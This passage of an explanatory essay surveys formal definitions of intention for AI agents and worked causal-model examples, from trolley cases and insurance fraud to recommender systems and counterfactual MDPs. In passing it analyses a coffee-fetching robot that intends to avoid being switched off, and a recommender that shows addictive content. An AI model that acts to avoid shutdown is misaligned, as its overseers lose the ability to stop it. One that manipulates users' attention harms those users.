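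Comparing an action only with doing nothing can also hide an intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to the agent, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin the agent's new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, the agent's only intention is to save George, because doing nothing would also keep the shoes clean. If we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intends to spare the shoes, because saving those two would be worth 19, more than saving George, if the shoes stayed clean regardless.

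Adding an alternative to the reference set never makes a passing set fail, but it can make a smaller set pass, so it can add an intention, as with the shoes, or remove one, as with the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the default action, which is usually the least burdensome, and any action that would be appropriate from another point of view, such as the one society considers moral. They accept that people may disagree about which actions these are. In a trial, for example, the defence would compare saving George with doing nothing, and the prosecution would compare it with saving two people. An action can't belong to its own reference set, so if the action is the default, we need another comparison.

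### Choosing the variables

The test's result can also change when we describe the same events with different variables. In the loop version of the trolley problem, pulling the lever saves the five only because the trolley hits the man on the side track. Suppose stopping the trolley is worth 5 to the agent, the man's death is worth −1 and pulling the lever is worth −0.1. Pulling the lever is then worth 3.9 in total, compared with 0 for not pulling it.

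One model has a variable for the trolley hitting the man, which causes both his death and the trolley's stop. Another combines the hit and the death in a single variable, which causes the stop. We compare the value of pulling the lever, 3.9, with the value of leaving it alone:

| Outcome fixed as if the agent had pulled the lever | Hit and death separate | Hit and death combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley hits the man | 4 | – |
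| Man dies | −1 | 4 |
| Trolley stops | 5 | 5 |

In the model with separate variables, the agent intends to hit the man and to stop the trolley but not to kill him, because the other five would still be in danger if he died without the trolley hitting him. In the combined model, fixing his death also stops the trolley, so the agent intends to kill him, even though the agent's utilities and the events on the track are the same in both models.

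Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the combined model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This makes the choice of model less arbitrary by tying it to how the agent thinks. But two people could both be certain that the man will die, even though only one of them can imagine him surviving. On this account, only the person who cannot imagine it intends to kill him, and it would be strange for a court to convict that person and acquit the other.

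Legal theorists discuss similar cases as "inseparable effects". Kimberly Ferzan describes someone who claims to intend to decapitate a person but not to kill them. On the conventional view, people intend a result if it is why they acted, so the claim could be true, but most of us reject it. Ferzan challenges the view that people intend exactly what motivates them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test is a version of the conventional view, so a modeller who gives the decapitation and the death separate variables will get the answer that most of us reject. Using one variable for both would fix this case but would not tell us how closely two events must be connected before we combine them.

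The agent can come to intend the man's death without any change of variables if his death is useful in itself. Suppose he is on an ordinary side track that does not rejoin the main line, and is about to blow up ten other people. His death is now worth 10 − 1 = 9, and pulling the lever is worth 5 + 9 − 0.1 = 13.9. If the same outcomes happened without pulling the lever, saving the five would be worth 5, killing the man 9, and both together 14. Only both together are worth at least 13.9, so the agent intends both to save the five and to kill the man.

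### The student's missing job

A student can study or not. If she studies, she gets good grades, and the grades get her a job. Good grades add 10 to her utility, the job adds another 10, and studying subtracts 1. Either reward alone would be enough to make her study, so we would expect her to intend to get both.

Studying is worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If the job were certain anyway, not studying would be worth only 10, so the job alone fails the test. If the grades were certain anyway, the job would follow from them and not studying would be worth 20, which is more than 19, so the grades alone pass. The set containing both the grades and the job also passes but isn't minimal, so the test implies that she intends to get good grades and does not intend to get the job.

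The result can be the same even if she cares far more about the job than the grades. If the grades are worth 2 and the job 1,000, studying is worth 1,001 after its cost of 1. Not studying is worth 1,000 with the job fixed, which is slightly less than studying, and 1,002 with the grades fixed, which is more. So she still doesn't intend to get the job, although it accounts for nearly all the value of studying. If the grades were worth only 0.5, studying would be worth 999.5 and the job would pass the test on its own. The test excludes the job whenever the grades' own value exceeds the cost of studying. It doesn't exclude Bob's money in this way, because he doesn't value the fire for itself.

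Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with noticing the problem, and they solve it by adding another variable. Suppose the student values good grades for the sense of accomplishment they give her. The grades now cause the accomplishment and the job, each worth 10. Fixing the accomplishment or the job alone makes not studying worth 10, while fixing both makes it worth 20, so together they form a minimal set. The grades alone are still a minimal set too. She therefore intends the grades as a means, and the accomplishment and the job as ends.

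The new model gives the right answer, but the definition doesn't require us to build it. We added the variable because we already thought she intended to get the job. It would be safer to give every means and every end its own variable from the start, at least when a means to a further goal also has value in itself. But this conflicts with combining the hit and the death in the trolley case, so a modeller can't follow one simple rule about how finely to divide events.

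### Agents that intend nothing

Because this definition requires a minimal set, an agent can intend to affect something only if its action is strictly better than every alternative in the reference set. If some alternative is at least as good when nothing is fixed, the empty set passes. Every other set contains the empty set, so no other set can be minimal, and the agent doesn't intend to affect anything.

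Suppose Bob's garage is worth 10 to him instead of 2, so that burning it and leaving it alone are both worth 0. If he burns it, he intends the action, because no alternative is better, but he doesn't intend any of its effects. If the garage is worth 9.99, burning it is worth 0.01 and he intends to get the money. It is hard to believe that such a small difference decides whether he burned his garage for the insurance.

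When an agent has more than one alternative, we can sometimes avoid this by changing the reference set. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to prefer it to the other, so if the reference set includes the other tin, she intends nothing. If the reference set contains only buying no soup, she intends to have soup for lunch. Bob has only one alternative, so we can't change the reference set in his case.

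The definitions handle weakness of will less well. A smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and the harm at −5, so smoking is worth −3 to her and abstaining is worth 0, but she smokes anyway. Under the definitions, she intends neither to smoke nor to get any pleasure from it, although she would probably say she lit the cigarette for the pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether "akrasia", or acting against one's own better judgement, is possible depends partly on how a theory relates intention to evaluation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner relate them as closely as possible by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

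We could reply that her utilities should represent what moves her at the time rather than what she thinks best on reflection. Smoking would then be worth more than abstaining and, by the test, she would count as smoking for pleasure. But an analyst who always adjusts the utilities to fit the action can never discover that someone acted against their own preferences, which makes weakness of will impossible by definition.

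Machines that make mistakes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a car near a pedestrian always does better by braking but brakes only 90 per cent of the time. Under the definitions, the car has an intention when it brakes and none when it doesn't. That may be the right answer if the lapses are random, but if they have a pattern, we more likely have the wrong utility function. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents don't really have complete probabilities and utilities, and suggest examining other rules of choice, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad.

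### How much computation the test takes

Checking whether an agent intended an action is fairly easy. We compute the expected utility of each available action, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions and settings of the background factors. But the number of settings can be large. A model with 20 two-valued background factors has more than a million.

Checking which outcomes an agent intends to affect is harder, because we may have to search through sets of variables. With 30 outcome variables, there are more than a billion sets. To show that a set is minimal, we also have to show that every smaller set inside it fails. Removing one variable at a time isn't enough, because fixing an extra outcome can turn a pass into a failure. For example, if Rufus's death is worth 90 to Louis, Sibella's death is worth 10 and the bomb carries a 10 per cent chance of jail,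 then fixing Rufus's death makes doing nothing worth 90, which is more than the bomb's 80. If we also fix the jail outcome, Louis faces the risk of jail even if he does nothing, so doing nothing is worth only 70.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class ask whether something exists that meets a condition in every one of many possible cases, and computer scientists believe they are harder than the better-known NP-complete problems. Here, the question is whether there is a passing set for which every smaller set fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. The time needed to check only sets of up to *k* variables grows polynomially with the number of variables, with *k* as the exponent. For 30 variables and a limit of three, there are 4,526 sets to check, including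 the empty one. This limit would miss cases in which an agent acts for four reasons, each sufficient by itself.

### Human judgements of intention

An earlier version of the test came from research into how people judge one another. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) used influence diagrams and removed outcomes from the diagram instead of fixing them. Under this definition, an agent intends a minimal set of outcomes whose removal would change its best policy. In the ordinary trolley problem, someone who pulls the lever would have no reason to pull it if the five people on the main track were removed from the diagram, but would still pull it if the man on the side track were removed.

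A test of intention can cover plans with more than one decision. Suppose a trolley is heading toward one person on the main track, and five people are on a side track. One lever diverts the trolley onto the side track, and a second diverts it from there onto an empty track. The best plan is to pull both levers, which saves everyone, and an agent following that plan intends to save all six people. On its own, the first pull seems to endanger five people to save one, so we have to know what the agent means to do next to judge it.

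An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utilities and has to infer them from the action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this by giving the observer prior probabilities for what the agent might want, working out what each possible agent would do, and discarding those that would have acted differently. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10 per cent of people want whoever is on the side track to die and always pull the lever. Everyone else pulls it if doing so saves more people than it kills, and otherwise pulls it by mistake 5 per cent of the time. If someone kills one person to save five, the probability that they intended to kill stays at 0.1, because everyone would do so. If someone kills two people to save one, it rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69.

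The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to compare their full model with human judgements. Each participant read trolley stories in which a man called Hank diverts the trolley onto the side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and the stories covered the 11 combinations in which at least one track held a single person. Participants answered yes or no to whether Hank's action was morally permissible, whether he acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to say whether Hank probably believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

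In every combination, participants were more likely to think Hank acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. They most often inferred an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother. They also found the action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when the victim was his brother. When Hank saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, and this inference was stronger the more strangers died.

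The model predicts permissibility from the inferred probability that Hank intended harm and from the number of lives saved minus the number lost. It converts each into a score between 0 and 1, then weights the intention score by 0.8 and the lives score by 0.2. If Hank kills one stranger to save five and the probability of intended harm is 0.1, the intention score is about 0.80 and the lives score about 0.77, so the predicted permissibility is about 0.80. If that probability were 0.5 and the outcome were the same, the intention score would drop to about 0.20 and the prediction to about 0.31.

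The model's predictions correlated with the participants' averaged answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95. Both correlations are high, but they measure how well the researchers could fit the model to answers they already had. In the fitted model, a brother counts as much as 30 strangers to anyone who puts loved ones first, and other stories might require a different number.

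The experiment also used only the ordinary side track, where the deaths are a side effect unless Hank wants them. It therefore tests how people infer what someone wants, but provides little evidence about how they separate means from side effects. For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on John Mikhail's earlier finding that people consider pulling the lever less permissible there than on the ordinary side track. Their model explains this difference by an intention to hit the man but not to kill him. An intention to kill would explain it equally well, and distinguishing the two would require asking people about the hit and the death separately.

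## Testing which outcomes were intended, and in which circumstances

The reason a recommender system keeps its users watching may differ between users. Some would have switched off if it had shown them anything else, while others fell asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test can show that the system intends to affect whether people watch, but it gives one answer for all users. Ward and colleagues revise the test so that it applies to a particular outcome in a particular setting.

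### Two faults in the earlier definition

Under the earlier definition, an agent that intends to affect a variable intends it to take the best value the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that under this definition an agent can intend an outcome it cannot influence, and can fail to intend the outcome it acted to bring about.

They illustrate both faults with the sleeping users. Suppose a fifth of users fall asleep with the app running, whatever it shows. Half of the rest watch only comedy or addictive content, and the other half watch only drama or addictive content. A user who watches is worth 1 to the system, and a sleeping user is worth 2 because the app plays all night. Showing everyone addictive content is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and showing everyone comedy is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

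If all users were going to behave as they do under the addictive policy, showing comedy would also be worth 1.2, so the system intends to affect viewing. But the best possible result is a sleeping user, so the earlier definition implies that the system intends to cause only this result. Yet the system can't put anyone to sleep, and it chose addictive content to hold the attention of people who were awake.

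Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define what it means to intend an outcome "in" a setting, but none of their conditions depends on the setting. The result is therefore the same whether the viewer is a drama fan who can't stop watching or someone who fell asleep an hour ago.

### Fixing an outcome only in some settings

The revised definition uses a "contextual intervention", which replaces a variable's equation in some settings and leaves it unchanged in the others. For example, we could guarantee that drama fans watch while comedy fans behave as usual. Whether a user watches then depends directly on the background factor for the user's taste, so the variables no longer have separate background factors. We can still solve the equations in order.

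An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. We can choose a set of variables **Y** that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in **Y**, such that *e* is one of the settings for *O*.
2. Some alternative policy π′ in the reference set would be at least as good as π if, in the chosen settings, each variable in **Y** had the value it has under π:

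   EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with **Y** fixed as under π in the chosen settings)

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

The first condition allows an agent to act for several reasons at once, as Louis does when he wants two people dead, and each reason can apply in different settings. The second is the earlier test of whether the agent would still have a reason to act. The third still excludes side effects, and now also excludes settings in which the outcome would have happened anyway. All the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs.

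When Bob can't check whether his insurance is still valid and puts the chance at 0.5, the fire is worth 3 to him. If valid insurance paid him with or without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, more than the fire. He therefore intentionally causes the payout in the setting where the insurance is valid. In the other setting he gets nothing whatever he does, so fixing that result makes no difference and the third condition excludes that outcome.

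If the insurance has lapsed, Bob causes no payout, intentionally or otherwise. But he still acted with the intention of being paid, because his model includes a setting in which the fire would have brought him the money. Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model this way to meet Ashton's requirement that intent not depend on success.

The third condition is less convincing when some settings are much more probable than others. Suppose two clerks handle claims, and both pay whenever the insurance is valid. Bob assigns probability 0.4 to the insurance being valid and the first clerk handling the claim, and 0.1 to it being valid and the second clerk handling the claim. Fixing the payout only where the first clerk handles the claim makes leaving the garage alone worth 4, which is more than 3. Fixing the payout only where the second clerk handles the claim makes leaving the garage alone worth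 1. The first clerk's setting is therefore the only minimal choice, so under this condition Bob does not intentionally cause the payout if the second clerk signs it.

If there were five clerks, each with a 0.1 probability of handling a valid claim, any three of their settings would form a minimal choice. Each clerk belongs to some group of three, so Bob would intentionally cause the payout whichever clerk signed it. It is hard to see why the insurer's staffing should matter. A looser rule would count every setting in which fixing the payout would make the alternative better. This would avoid the problem for Bob and still exclude the sleeping users.

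### Why the recommender shows addictive content

Ward and colleagues' original version of the recommender has two equally likely settings, one for each preference, and nobody falls asleep in either. The system can observe which preference the user has.

Always showing addictive content has an expected utility of 1, and always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.5. If drama fans were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy would also have an expected utility of 1. Guaranteeing that comedy fans watch would not raise the utility of showing comedy, because they would watch it anyway. So when the alternative is always showing comedy, the system intentionally causes drama fans to watch, but it does not intentionally cause comedy fans to watch.

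Other alternatives give other answers:

| Alternative to "always addictive" | Expected utility | Whose watching we must fix | Whom the system intentionally causes to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | Drama fans | Drama fans |
| Always drama | 0.5 | Comedy fans | Comedy fans |
| Always the genre the user doesn't like | 0 | Everyone | Everyone |
| Always the genre the user prefers | 1 | Nobody | Nobody |

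In the last row, the policy of matching the user's preference is as good as showing addictive content even when we fix nothing, so the empty set satisfies the second condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge minimality against the whole reference set at once, so including this one policy removes every intention.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the system intentionally causes the user to watch. That conclusion requires either leaving the matching policy out of the reference set or judging minimality against one alternative at a time. The wording of their third condition allows the one-at-a-time reading without requiring it, but their proofs use a single alternative throughout, as does their restatement of the earlier definition in an appendix. On that reading, the system intentionally causes both kinds of user to watch, because some alternative in the table gives that result for each.

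Taking alternatives one at a time also solves the problem with Daniel, the philanthropist. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, and adding a second programme to the reference set no longer removes the clinics from what he intends. In general, adding an alternative can now add an intention but never remove one. This doesn't help with Bob's case if burning the garage and leaving it alone are equally good, because he has no third option.

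The disadvantage is that including one implausible alternative in the reference set can add an intention that Bob is unlikely to have. Suppose Bob could also burn down his house, which would bring the same insurance money but cost him 100. Burning the house is worth 10 − 100 = −90, while burning the garage is worth 8. If we fix the house as still standing, burning it is worth 10, which is more than 8, so Bob counts as burning his garage with the intention of keeping his house. That sounds natural only if he had been seriously considering burning the house, so we still have to choose the reference set with care.

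We can infer little about manipulation from the verdict that the recommender intends people to watch. Matching their preferences would get them to watch equally well, so the system's utility does not explain why it chose addictive content instead.

### Intended outcomes and actual causes

The new definition rules out intending what one can't influence. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an "actual cause" of that outcome in the agent's own model. They adapt the concept from Halpern, who developed it with Judea Pearl to decide what caused a particular event. An event *C* = *c* is an actual cause of *O* = *o* in a setting if:

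1. Both events happen in that setting.
2. There is another value *c*′, and a set of other variables, such that *O* would not have been *o* if *C* had been *c*′ and those other variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of *C* = *c* satisfies the first two conditions.

If the set of other variables is empty, the second condition is the ordinary "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to explain why this test is not enough. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. The third condition excludes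 irrelevant additions to a cause. If dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, dropping it and sneezing does not count as a cause.

To prove the theorem, suppose the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in setting *e*. Fixing the outcome in *e* would then change nothing, so we could drop *e* from the chosen settings without affecting the comparison. The chosen set would not be minimal, which contradicts the third condition of intention. So the alternative must lead to a different outcome in *e*, and the agent's decision passes the "but for" test there. The converse does not hold, since Bob's fire is an actual cause of the loss of Alice's car, which he did not intend.

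The proof works without holding other variables fixed, so it establishes a condition that is stronger than actual causation and probably too strong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black is waiting nearby and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. The poisoning is an actual cause of Smith's death for the same reason that Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking.

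Suppose Jones thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone like Black is waiting. Smith's death has a utility of 10 for Jones and the act of poisoning has a utility of -1, so the expected utility is 9 for poisoning and about 0.1 for doing nothing. By the new definition, Jones intentionally causes the death if Black is absent. He does not if Black is there, because Smith then dies whatever Jones decides, and by a corollary of the theorem an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that every policy would have produced.

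Jones has the same beliefs and does the same thing in both cases, so it seems wrong to call only one of them an intentional killing. If we reply that the poisoning had the same purpose in both and only its contribution to the outcome differed, then the definition measures something besides Jones's reasons for acting.

### Causal paths and incentives

The diagram alone can sometimes show that an agent does not intend an outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable, the diagram must contain a path of arrows from the decision to that variable and on to a utility variable. The proof assumes that each variable in the original model has its own independent background factor.

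Bob's diagram has such a path through the payout, so he may intend to be paid. It has no such path through Alice's car, so he can't intend the loss of the car. We can conclude this without knowing how much he values anything.

A path does not prove intention. Ward and colleagues prove in their second theorem only that, for any diagram with such a path, the agent intentionally causes the outcome under some equations and probabilities. If Bob dislikes Alice enough for the loss of her car to be worth 1 to him, his utility is 10*I* + *C* − 2*D* and there is a path through the car. Setting the fire is now worth 9. Leaving the garage alone is worth 10 if he is paid anyway, but only 1 if the car is destroyed anyway, so he still intends only to be paid.

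*Agent Incentives* uses the same pattern of arrows to identify an "instrumental control incentive". To test for one, we let the agent follow an optimal policy but give one variable the value it would have had under a different decision. The agent has this incentive on the variable if, for every optimal policy, some such substitution changes the expected utility. With his original utility, 10*I* − 2*D*, Bob gets 8 from the fire. If he burns the garage but *I* has the value it would have had without a fire, he gets −2, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the payout. If only *C* has its no-fire value, he still gets 8, so he has no such incentive on the car.

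Ward and colleagues take the shared pattern as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. Each step lies on the path from its decision to its utility. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on, it could stop taking precautions against being switched off, so under their definition it intends to stay on.

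Bob can still have an instrumental control incentive on the car without intending its loss. When the loss is worth 1 to him, burning the garage gives him 9, or 8 if the car somehow survives. He has the incentive because he would benefit from controlling what happens to the car, but he doesn't intend its loss because that isn't why he lit the fire.

The revision doesn't change the result for the student who studies for good grades and a job. Her case has only one setting, which leaves nothing to choose between, so the full definition still doesn't count the job as intended. The diagram correctly allows for that intention, because it contains a path from studying through the job to her utility. The definition counts the job only if we add the extra variable for her sense of accomplishment.

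### Why transition probabilities are not enough

To apply the new definition, we have to know what each action would have led to in the same setting. A Markov decision process gives only the probability of each result for each action taken separately. Suppose there are ten equally likely settings and the agent's utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Action *a* succeeds in settings 1 to 9. Action *b* succeeds in half of the settings, but two models disagree about which half:

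| | Settings 1–5 | Settings 6–9 | Setting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a*, both models | Success | Success | Failure |
| Action *b*, first model | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Action *b*, second model | Failure | Success | Success |

In both models, *a* has a 0.9 chance of success and *b* has a 0.5 chance, so the models correspond to the same MDP. The agent chooses *a*, the setting is number 3, and the agent succeeds. Did the agent intentionally cause that success?

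In the first model, *b* is as good as *a* only if we fix success in all of settings 6 to 9. Since *b* already succeeds in setting 3, fixing success there adds nothing, so the agent does not intentionally cause success in that setting. In the second model, we can make *b* as good as *a* by fixing success in any four of settings 1 to 5. Four are enough because *b* also succeeds in setting 10, where *a* fails. Some of these groups of four include setting 3, so the agent intentionally causes success there.

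Averaging over settings doesn't solve the problem for an observer who sees the success but not the setting, because the probability that the agent intentionally caused the success is 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. More trials would not help either, just as they could not settle whether Alice would have lost her car anyway. In both models, however, the agent intends to affect whether it succeeds, since fixing the outcome in every setting makes *b* worth 0.9. The MDP is therefore enough here to determine whether the agent intends to affect its success, but not whether it intentionally caused a particular success.

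The collision equation for the car, with its background factor *E*, also depends on this choice. Under that equation, a fast car that brakes hits the pedestrian when *E* is at most 3, and one that keeps its speed does so when *E* is at most 8. If *E* is 9, the car would miss the pedestrian even without braking, so a car that brakes does not intentionally avoid the collision. We could instead have written an equation under which a fast car that keeps its speed hits the pedestrian when *E* is from 3 to 10. Every transition probability would be the same, but with a penalty of 10 for a collision, the braking car would intentionally avoid the collision when *E* is 9.

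### How Oberst and Sontag choose a model

Doctors face the same difficulty when they ask whether a patient who died would have lived with different treatment. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out that data cannot determine which causal model is right, and they look for assumptions that match our intuitions about causes.

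A standard assumption for two actions and two outcomes, called monotonicity, is that if one action makes success more probable than the other, there is no setting in which only the less reliable action succeeds. The second of the ten-setting models violates this assumption in setting 10, where *b* succeeds and *a* fails. Assuming monotonicity therefore leaves the first model, in which the agent does not intentionally cause the success in setting 3.

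An MDP often has more than two possible next states, and monotonicity doesn't cover these cases. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second probability divided by the first | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

One way to produce these probabilities is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, and pick a random point. Suppose the agent takes the first action and outcome 2 occurs. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action the same point would fall in the segment for outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would fall in the segment for outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, but it changes which outcome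 would have occurred under the alternative action.

The first of these answers is odd because the alternative turns a 2 into a 3, even though it makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome *i* occurred, a different action could have led to outcome *j* only if it would have multiplied the probability of *j* by a larger factor than that of *i*. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so a 2 could have become a 4 but not a 3. They prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

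Stability excludes some models without specifying a single one, so they propose a particular model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. Each outcome *j* receives a score, and the outcome with the highest score occurs:

score of *j* = ln *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ, where *g*ⱼ = −ln(−ln *u*ⱼ)

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of *j* under the chosen action, and each *u*ⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Outcome *j* has the highest score with probability *p*ⱼ. The *g* terms are the background factors. To answer a counterfactual question, we draw values of *g* that are consistent with what happened, replace the old probabilities with those for the other action, and see which outcome now has the highest score. The outcome can change only if another outcome's probability has risen relative to that of the observed one, which is why the model is stable.

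Oberst and Sontag tried the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The simulated doctors followed a nearly ideal policy, taking a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. The researchers then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and learned a second policy from the remaining records. This policy was much worse than the doctors', but two standard evaluation methods rated it as better, and the average over counterfactual outcomes overrated it to a similar degree.

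The individual counterfactuals were more useful. The model implied that about 10 per cent of the patients had died under the doctors' policy but would probably have lived under the learned one. The full record of one such patient showed that the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals were wrong because the MDP left out glucose, and they helped only because someone could check them against information the model lacked. An analyst who used them to decide what the learned policy intended could not check them in this way.

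The Gumbel-max model is also just one of many possible choices. Oberst and Sontag say that it may be realistic in some settings, and that they know of no other model that is stable and can produce any set of probabilities, though they have not proved that none exists.

### Bounds instead of a single model

A more cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all models with the same transition probabilities. In the ten-setting example, the probability that *b* would have failed, given that *a* succeeded, is between 4/9 and 5/9 in every such model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives such bounds for MDPs in general.

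The number of possible models makes this difficult. A setting specifies the next state for every combination of current state and action, so even an MDP with three states and two actions has 3⁶ = 729 kinds of setting at each step. An earlier method searched over the probabilities of all of them. Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to formulas a computer can evaluate directly.

Without further assumptions, the bounds can be useless. In one of their examples, a system in state 0 moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in state 1 it moves to state 0 or 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. It starts in state 0 and moves to state 1. The probability that it would have moved to state 2 if it had started in state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. This is because the observed move occurs in settings with a total probability of 0.4, and these could be exactly the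 settings in which state 1 leads to state 0, or they could all be settings in which it leads to state 2.

Under the Gumbel-max model, the counterfactual probability of moving to state 2 is 0.65, slightly above the ordinary probability of 0.6. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable because the system could have moved to state 2 from its actual starting point and did not. They add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, under which observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely. Together with stability, this assumption narrows the probability from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 0.6.

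All of that precision comes from the assumptions, since the data are the same as before. The assumptions are plausible, but someone trying to prove that an agent intended a particular result could not test them by running more trials. We need them only if the verdict changes within the unrestricted range, and in that case the dispute is about the causal model.

The transition probabilities may be uncertain too, because researchers usually estimate them from a limited number of trials. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the bounds to MDPs in which each probability is known only to within an interval. They also look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better result under every compatible model. In their example, a different dose at one step seems to save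 a patient with sepsis, but under other probabilities that fit the same records, the patient would have deteriorated whatever the dose.

Suppose the trials show only that *a* succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and *b* with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability that *b* would have failed when *a* succeeded could then be as low as (0.85 − 0.6)/0.85 (about 0.29) or as high as 0.6/0.85 (about 0.71). With exact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the range was 0.44 to 0.56.

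## Reading intention from a policy or a record of actions

After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators may have its software and a log of its movements but not know its utility function. Tests of whether an agent would still have acted compare expected utilities, so they can't be applied to this evidence alone. The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues needs only a Markov decision process, the car's policy and a set of target states, in this case collisions. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have more often tried to infer an agent's goals from its actions.

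### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

From any state *s*, some policy gives the event its highest probability, Pmax(*s*), and some policy gives it its lowest, Pmin(*s*). The agent's own policy gives a probability Pπ(*s*) somewhere between them. The scope of agency is the distance between the two extremes, and the intention quotient is the position of the agent's policy within that distance:

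scope(*s*) = Pmax(*s*) − Pmin(*s*)
quotient(*s*) = (Pπ(*s*) − Pmin(*s*)) ÷ (Pmax(*s*) − Pmin(*s*))

When the small example's car is still far from the pedestrian, its choices can put the probability of a collision anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so its scope of agency is 0.8. Its four plans score as follows:

| Plan | Probability of collision | Quotient for colliding |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, brake | 0 | 0 |
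| Keep, brake | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Brake, keep | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Keep, keep | 0.8 | 1 |

If an agent knew everything about its surroundings and pursued the event above all else, its quotient would be exactly 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not require this value, because real agents have imprecise sensors, limited computing power and mistaken ideas about other road users. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which revises the method, Cano Córdoba adds that an agent may also fall short of 1 because its training stopped early or because it was balancing several goals.

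The analyst can restrict the policies that set the two extremes, since it would be unfair, for example, to compare a car with one that stops when nobody is near. Such restrictions affect the score. If we exclude "brake, brake" as unreasonably slow, the lowest probability of a collision rises to 0.3, and the quotient for "keep, brake" falls from 0.375 to 0.

A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the extremes. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation, with probabilities in place of rewards:

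Pmax(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × Pmax(*s*′)

Pmax is 1 in every target state. For Pmin we replace the maximum with a minimum, and for Pπ we use the action that the agent's policy selects. In the small example, the highest probability of a collision is 0.4 from "near, slow" and 0.8 from "near, fast", so from far away it is 0.8. The time needed to compute these probabilities grows polynomially with the size of the MDP. If the agent is a neural network, someone must first work out which action it selects in each relevant state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues offer no method for doing this.

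### From one state to a whole record

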